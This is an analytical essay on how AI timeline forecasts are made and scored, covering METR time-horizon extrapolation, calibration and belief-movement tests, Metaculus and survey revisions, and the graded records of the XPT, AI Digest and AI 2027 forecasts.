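In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut takes about a third of a doubling to recover, so it adds 29 days to the wait at the fastest of the three rates and 63 days at the slowest. If the correction lowered the horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, it would also make recent growth look slightly slower. The correction still matters much less than the choice of start year.

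Reliability has a larger effect. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, METR originally found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. Making up a factor of five takes 2.3 doublings:

| Doubling time | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon at 50% success | Wait at 80% success |
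|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 620 days | 827 days |
| 131 days | 913 days | 1,217 days |
| 196 days | 1,365 days | 1,820 days |

This assumes that the factor of five stays the same and that both horizons double at the same pace, as they roughly did up to 2025.

The choice of 2,000 hours is also open to question. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon takes about 520 days to grow from 16 hours to Jurkovic's month and a half, and about 1,350 days to reach Lifland's ten years. Their figures refer to 80% success, so this comparison shows only how much the result depends on the required horizon.

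All of these calculations begin roughly where the measurements end. METR says on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them to find out how long they take. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring the trend by 2027. If it does, forecasters would lose their most direct way to tell whether the time horizon is still growing exponentially or has begun to grow faster than that.

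The existing measurements also have faults. Kokotajlo believes the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the short ones. He also notes that METR's curve-fitting can give a model a shorter horizon after it improves on some of the tasks. He doubts that either problem matters much in practice, but an interval for the doubling time would not account for either.

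### Biological anchors, an older case

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model had far wider inputs, with reference points for training compute many orders of magnitude apart. Cotra weighted them by hand, so the median of about 2050 partly reflects her judgement about which biological comparison is relevant.

Karnofsky defended the model as a way to bound rather than pinpoint the date of transformative AI. That is a reasonable use for such wide ranges, but the bounds also depend on the rest of the model. The late bound assumes that enough compute will eventually produce transformative AI. The early bound depends on how fast usable compute grows, and the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Even such a wide range for one input couldn't make up for that omission. Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's later GATE model added this feedback, and the AI Futures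 Project reports that GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034.

### The comparison with physics

Physicists have the same problem with quantities they can measure directly. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared past measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate values. The stated errors tended to be too small, so the later values fell outside them more often than they should have.

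Experimenters probably underestimate their errors partly because repeating a measurement reveals random scatter but not a fault that affects every reading equally, such as a badly calibrated instrument. The error in the *AI 2027* code similarly affected every simulation. If careful experimenters with good theories underestimate such faults, forecasters with a short data series and many intuitive inputs can hardly assume they have avoided them.

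The comparison is a reason to suspect that the interval of an AI forecast is too narrow, but it can't be used to work out how much to widen it. The speed of light is constant, so physicists can check old error estimates against later, more accurate measurements. The date of the first automated coder depends on what companies and governments do in the meantime, and forecasters will see only one outcome. Physicists also usually state small errors based on repeated measurements, whereas Lifland's intervals already cover decades and include allowances for mistakes. His final interval could be too wide even if the model's own interval is too narrow. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates, as modellers already do in climate science and economics.

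## What calibration means, and what can be tested before the event

AGI will arrive at most once, so no one can ever tell from its date whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Two kinds of fault can be detected before the event. Forecasters' intervals can exclude one another, so that most of them must be wrong, and a forecaster can revise a forecast more than the news justifies. When a computer scientist surveyed readers of his website about AI, many of their intervals were incompatible. The published 80% intervals for AGI and similar targets do overlap, and although the revisions look erratic, a rational but very uncertain forecaster could have made them.

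### Scores for resolved forecasts

Suppose Clara gives 80% intervals for 20 unrelated quantities and 12 of the true values fall inside them. Her coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is 60%, whereas a calibrated forecaster would catch 16 on average. The chance that a calibrated forecaster catches 12 or fewer is the sum of

C(20, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(20 − i)

for i from 0 to 12, or about 3%. Clara is probably overconfident.

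With fewer intervals, the same coverage is much weaker evidence of miscalibration. If Clara had given five intervals and caught three, a calibrated forecaster would catch three or fewer 26% of the time. Even 20 intervals are too few to identify many overconfident people. Someone whose intervals catch 60% of values in the long run has a 42% chance of catching 13 or more out of 20.

Short-range AI questions resolve much sooner than forecasts of AGI, but 20 questions about the same year of progress are not 20 independent tests, because one surprise can make most of the forecasts wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

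The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Her average Brier score is 0.21. A colleague says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains as often as he says. He is equally well calibrated but much sharper, and his score is better, at 0.09. The Brier score depends on both qualities, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

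A calibrated forecaster who states a probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p). This expected score is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so it also measures how unsure the forecaster is.

### Intervals that exclude one another

Suppose k forecasters give 80% intervals for the same quantity and no two of the intervals overlap. The true value can lie in only one of them, so at least k − 1 forecasters are wrong. If all of them are calibrated, each misses on 20% of questions, which makes 0.2k misses per question on average. Let q be the share of questions on which their intervals are all disjoint. Those questions alone contribute at least (k − 1)q misses per question, so

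q ≤ 0.2k/(k − 1).

This holds even if the forecasters aren't independent. For intervals with other confidence levels, the chance of a miss replaces 0.2. The table gives the largest share of questions on which calibrated forecasters' intervals can all be disjoint.

| Number of forecasters | 50% intervals | 80% intervals | 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 30% | 15% |
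| 5 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

If two people's 80% intervals don't overlap on one question, that is weak evidence of miscalibration, since it could happen to calibrated forecasters on up to 40% of questions. The rate reaches 40% only if the two never miss on the same question and their intervals fail to overlap whenever one of them misses, so it should be much lower for calibrated people with similar information.

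Repeated clashes are much stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single clash. If two forecasters are both calibrated, the probability that they clash on all five of five independent questions is at most 0.4^5, or about 1%. But anyone counting clashes as evidence has to choose the questions beforehand. Ten forecasters also form 45 pairs, and the most opposed pair will look miscalibrated even if everyone is calibrated. Questions about AGI, the automated coder and superintelligence depend on the same underlying progress, so three clashes over them may provide little more evidence than one.

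This test is of almost no use for the published 80% intervals for AGI and similar targets. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all gave intervals for the automated coder that contain the beginning of 2030. Ord's interval for transformative AI contains it too. Their medians are years apart, but all four intervals would be correct if both milestones arrived then.

Some narrower intervals do not overlap. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 for the first general AI, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast, made that spring, runs from 2039 to 2065. Both groups could still be calibrated, because, as the table shows, two calibrated forecasters' 50% intervals could be disjoint on every question. The two groups also answered different questions.

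### Carlini's readers

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran a survey much better suited to this test. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he asked readers of his website about 30 questions. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the rest, readers gave a low and a high number that they were 90% sure the answer would fall between. The questions were about 2027 and 2030, and covered topics such as laundry robots, the value of AI companies and catastrophes caused by AI. Readers could answer as many as they liked and could stay anonymous.

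In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined readers' forecasts long before he could score them. For one question, readers estimated what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100%", which was certain to contain the result, but readers gave such narrow and scattered ranges that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini reports overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models were a fad.

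If readers are calibrated, 10% of their 90% intervals miss the true answer. If at least half of the readers miss on a share q of the questions, those questions alone produce an average miss rate of at least q/2, so q can't exceed 20%. One such question could be bad luck, but many would be very hard to reconcile with calibration. However, the questions overlap in subject, so a single wrong assumption could cause misses on several of them.

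Some of the ranges may be incompatible because readers had different contests in mind, or different ideas of an off-the-shelf system, and not because they disagreed about AI. Carlini's readers also chose to take part, had no money at stake and may never have stated a 90% interval before. The survey is good evidence that interested people give intervals that are much too narrow when they forecast AI, but it is weaker evidence about practised forecasters such as Lifland, who widens his intervals by hand to allow for his own mistakes.

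### How much a rational forecaster changes her mind

A forecaster's revisions can also be tested before the event. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compare how much a person's probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. They prove that for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

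The proof is short. Let p be her probability today and q her probability tomorrow, which she doesn't know yet. Her average expectation of q has to equal p, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now. It follows that

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty.

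In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, her forecast drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each first toss result happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

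Over the whole life of a question, the squared changes in a rational forecaster's probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is her first probability. If her total is regularly higher, she is overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. A total that is regularly lower means she is clinging to an old view or reacting too little.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. In sports betting markets, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal once the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. The test may therefore be more necessary for individual people forecasting AI than for a large crowd.

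The test needs a lot of data. For a single series that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound allows rejection at the 5% level only when total movement exceeds 5, and a tighter bound lowers this to 2.69. One swing from 25% to 75% adds 0.25, so a forecaster would have to make about eleven such swings to exceed even the lower threshold. They also describe a test that pools many series, but advise using it only when total movement is at least 3 and the series are independent. A forecaster who revises by ten percentage points once a year adds 0.01 each time, so reaching 3 would take 300 such revisions.

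The test misses some faults. A forecaster who updates perfectly from a false picture of AI can still pass. It also can't reject a single series of forecasts that barely moves, because a rational forecaster may have seen little news. Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at catching a steady drift in one direction, which is the pattern that makes people suspicious of AI timelines.

### Why a date should recede

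A forecast date has to move later, on average, for as long as the event doesn't happen. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has a 20% chance of happening each year. The mean wait is five years, and it is still five years after a year without the event, so the mean date has moved a year later. There was also a 20% chance that the event would happen in the first year, four years before the original mean date. The average change across both outcomes is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the forecaster isn't biased even though the date moves later in most years.

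This is a constant-hazard forecast, meaning that the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same until the event happens. Its median also moves one month later for every month that passes. The medians of other forecasts move faster or slower. If a forecaster gave F% probability to the period that has just passed without the event, and she has learned nothing else, her new median is the date that used to be her (50 + F/2)th percentile. If F is 2, her new median is her old 51st percentile, which is hardly any later. Boris, whose 80% interval runs from 2036 to 2045, could honestly keep giving 2040 as his median for years.

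An unchanged median can mean different things, depending on how much probability the forecaster gave to the years that have since passed. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If he had given those two years much probability, their passing without AGI would have moved his median later unless he also saw evidence of faster AI progress.

The theorem about movement also has a version for dates. On average, the squared changes in a rational forecaster's mean date should add up to the fall in her variance. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of dates, however much they move, can prove a forecaster irrational unless we also know her variance. Large revisions are consistent with rationality if she said all along that she was very unsure.

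In the August 2026 forecasts of the automated coder, Lifland's variance was about 369 squared years and Kokotajlo's about 1.7, by the rough three-point calculation. Lifland could revise his mean date by ten years three times without exceeding the average for his forecast, while two one-year revisions would put Kokotajlo above his. These are averages, not limits, but under this test a narrow forecast should be more stable than a wide one.

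### Metaculus's receding median

The Metaculus crowd has revised its date for the first "weakly general" AI many times. Its median in mid-2023 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its median at the start of 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. After mid-2023 the median mostly moved later, according to successive copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

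| Source and date | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, mid-2023 | January 2026 | Not reported | About 31 months |
| Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 months |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months |
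| Anthony's question on Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not reported | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | Not reported | 25 months |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's median moved 16 months later. A constant-hazard forecast would have moved 11 months, matching the time elapsed, so the crowd seems to have become more pessimistic about the pace of AI.

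But the August forecast didn't have a constant hazard. With a median wait of 20 months, a constant hazard would put the quartiles about 8 and 39 months away, while the crowd's were 4 and 57 months away. The crowd thought AI might well meet the criteria very soon, but that the wait could be long if it didn't. The median date in such a forecast should quickly move later once the early dates have passed without AI meeting the criteria.

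If the probability was spread evenly between adjacent published quartiles, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Ruling out those dates should move the median to the old 68th percentile, about 27 months later. If the probability was instead as dense just after the old median as just before it, the median should move only about 11 months. It actually moved 16 months, which is between these figures, so the crowd may have reacted only to the event not having happened.

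The starting month also matters. From December 2024 to July 2026, the median date moved about 20 months later in 19 months, almost exactly what a constant hazard would produce. For three years the crowd kept forecasting weakly general AI in roughly two years. Reasonable forecasts could produce this pattern, because a constant hazard with a two-year median gives about a one-in-three chance that the event doesn't happen within three years.

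By October 2026 the median was almost a year earlier than in July, which needs another explanation. Rapid progress in AI could be the reason, but the October forecast is also odd because it put a quarter of the crowd's probability on dates that had already passed, even though the question was still open. Its lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy.

Some users may never have updated old entries, and others may have thought that an existing system already met the criteria. Removing the probability on past dates and rescaling the rest moves the median to about November 2028, later than the July figure. The October date is therefore evidence of optimism only to an extent that depends on why that probability was still there. If users leave enough old entries in place, the median won't move later as it should, and the revision test can't separate the effect of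 outdated entries from a response to good news.

The crowd's takeoff forecast hardly changed over the same period. Its median estimate of the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 32.8 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months a year later.

### Surveys that moved earlier

The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved the other way. The researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 round. Their 50% dates for full automation of labour were 2164, 2116 and 2098. Because most of the probability in these forecasts lies decades away, one more year without HLMI should have made the dates only slightly later. The shift to earlier dates must therefore have had another, strong cause.

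New evidence may well explain the 13-year shift, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift also isn't excessive for a forecast whose 10th percentile is 20 years before its median.

However, the surveys don't follow the same people. AI Impacts contacted authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. Augenblick and Rabin's theorem applies to one person's beliefs, so it doesn't constrain the difference between two groups. The results could have shifted even if every respondent was rational and never changed their mind. A change in respondents alone seems unlikely to have caused two successive shifts in the same direction, but only asking the same people repeatedly could rule it out.

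### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, which avoids the problem of changing membership. Kokotajlo's early entries are reconstructed from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", not AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
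|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | None recorded | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
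| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men first moved their forecasts earlier by decades, then later by a few years during 2025. By August 2026, both had moved their medians for the automated coder earlier again, Lifland by more than two years.

A forecaster's median can change a lot even when their beliefs change modestly. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. If his median of 2030 that November corresponded to a 75% chance by 2040, the squares of these two changes add up to about 0.13. For a rational forecaster who starts at 30%, the squared changes should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question is settled. Kokotajlo's total would be less than two thirds of that, although his median had moved 40 years.

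From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland revised his median five times, each time to an earlier date. A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it immediately, so five in the same direction suggest that he reacted too slowly. He says that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and he may have dropped that discount too gradually. But five revisions are few, and AI progress may have surprised him each time.

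Some of his revisions came from evidence about AI. In 2022 he shortened his timeline by ten years because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in late 2024 he cited RE-Bench scores that were higher than he would have guessed. But he attributes his mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. This was reasonable if they knew something he didn't. If they didn't, he changed his forecast without learning anything about AI.

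In July 2025 he moved his forecast two years later, partly because he had corrected his timelines model. An ideal forecaster would have allowed in advance for errors in their own model by giving a wider interval. His stated intervals were wide enough to cover the change.

### New evidence and new forecasters

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared the AGI forecasts of well-known people and found that most moved their forecasts earlier from 2023 to 2025. During 2025, the Metaculus crowd, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

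We would expect forecasters to reverse direction together if they were all responding to the same news, but not if each were changing their mind at random. However, they would also reverse together if they were responding to one another, and we can't tell from this pattern whether the group as a whole overreacted. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, markets and models all show it. Their argument would be more persuasive if the people behind these methods didn't follow the same events and read each other's forecasts.

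New participants probably explain little of the Metaculus revision. The "weakly general" question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 the following July. If Metaculus weighted every entry equally and all the newcomers put the arrival date far in the future, they would have moved the median by about six months. The other ten months would have to come from earlier forecasters changing their entries, or from a rule that gives recent entries more weight.

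New evidence better explains most of these revisions, but that explanation is very flexible, because every few months there is enough AI news to justify a move in either direction. For a stricter test, researchers could ask a fixed panel several times a year for the probability of AGI by the same deadlines, such as the end of 2030 and the end of 2040. Those probabilities have a fixed scale, so researchers could compare movement with uncertainty directly instead of guessing at both from a series of medians. The panelists would still react to shared news, so even hundreds of them would take years to produce enough independent movement for a firm conclusion.

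## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Their forecasts of AI's wider effects have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. Interval coverage looks better. In a survey about 2025, 80% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time. But only seven questions had intervals, all about that same year, and the other records are also limited.

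### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the XPT, which covered AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

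The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
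| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

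The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress, although the AI and climate experts were mostly different people.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

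However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, so its good average comes from other topics. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but none that it beat the trend rule. The comparison pools all subjects, so it doesn't show how well the trend rule would have done on AI alone.

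The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had already found the same kind of error in forecasting contests he ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI researchers and superforecasters predicted scores on MATH and other benchmarks, and that the true scores landed at the extreme upper end of the forecasters' distributions. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off. By the second year the AI researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

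### Resolved questions on Metaculus

The published analyses of Metaculus's AI questions date from 2021 and 2023 and are now dated, since most of the questions came due before GPT-4 or soon after it. These analyses show less evidence that forecasts consistently erred in one direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred.

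In 2023 Metaculus scored its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. For the numerical questions it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score averaged over every question of the form "Will the answer be below x?". Lower is better on both scores.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
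| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and pushes probabilities towards the extremes. This helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the numerical ones. One of the analysts said that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that the push towards the extremes made this worse.

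Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd that gave the same probabilities as the real one. The simulated crowd scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. Metaculus was also evaluating forecasts from its own platform.

Prieto looked at a cash-prize tournament commissioned by his employer, Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall.

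The size of the misses is more worrying. When the crowd overestimated progress, the true value fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, values would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Prieto's overall test found no significant departure from calibration, but with 69 questions, only a large departure would be significant. The test measures the largest gap, at any percentile, between the share of true values that fell below it and the share that should have. At the usual 5% level, that gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points. If 25% of the true values had fallen below the 10th percentile, instead of 10%, that 15-point gap would not have been significant on its own.

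Prieto doubts that some of the questions are informative about AI. One set concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others asked for counts of papers over six months, which may depend on conference deadlines. Despite the prizes, the crowd did worse on these questions than on Metaculus's numerical questions in general. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat distribution over the possible range.

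### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI in the coming year, and 421 took part. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the AI researchers or the LEAP experts do. Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. He also took part, but because of these roles he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

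Participants could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one on each question. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
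| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

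The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some participants thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The close result on FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI, which usually gets somewhat lower scores, measured the outcome.

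Other outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so another model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower value.

Forecasts missed by the most on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest arose because revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, which few people expected.

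The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models:

| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

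The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. Participants had doubted that AI would give amateurs meaningful help with biological weapons. But this test is very small, since it consists of three ratings that one company gave its own models.

#### What 77% coverage means

Across the seven numerical questions, 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome. Coverage was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern.

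If the 906 intervals were independent, the margin of error on the 77% would be about three percentage points. But everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so one surprise could make many intervals miss together. Treating each question as a single observation widens the margin to about ten points. The long-run coverage of such forecasters could be anywhere from 67% to 87%, and even that range assumes the seven outcomes were unrelated.

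Participants who chose to give an interval may also have thought harder about their answers than the majority who didn't.

#### A high-scoring forecaster

Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, finished third in the survey. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She expected revenue of about $17 billion, missing the actual figure by almost half.

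Her median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. A new edition of the AI Digest survey, which closed in January, also covers 2026. Its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with events and estimates that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

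| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The mean over individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors instead averaged over categories, because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities are. They were grading their own predictions, but averaging this way lowered their score.

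Other grades also needed judgement. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had shared in April 2025, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for what the authors told the public, because readers saw the curve.

The scenario did especially badly on how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders says the figure is low mostly because the estimate of the starting level changed, and only partly because growth since then has been slow. Nobody has a reliable outcome to grade against, and the estimates of the coding speed-up that Lifland and colleagues cite range from 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, to the four times that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026.

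The authors judge most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on track. Some of these were easy to get right. For example, the authors concede that AI companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out.

The scenario described one plausible course of events and ran ahead of its authors' medians for AGI, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, so the grade of 65% doesn't show that those forecasts were too early. The scenario also gave no probabilities, so it can't be scored for calibration. Progress later sped up, at least in programming. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

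The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer self-graded record with the same limitation. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, the 48% success rate could come from overconfident forecasters or from cautious ones who chose bold predictions. The report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. For instance, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early.

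### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

Two of LEAP's questions already have partial results. For one of them, the panel forecast in late 2025 the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

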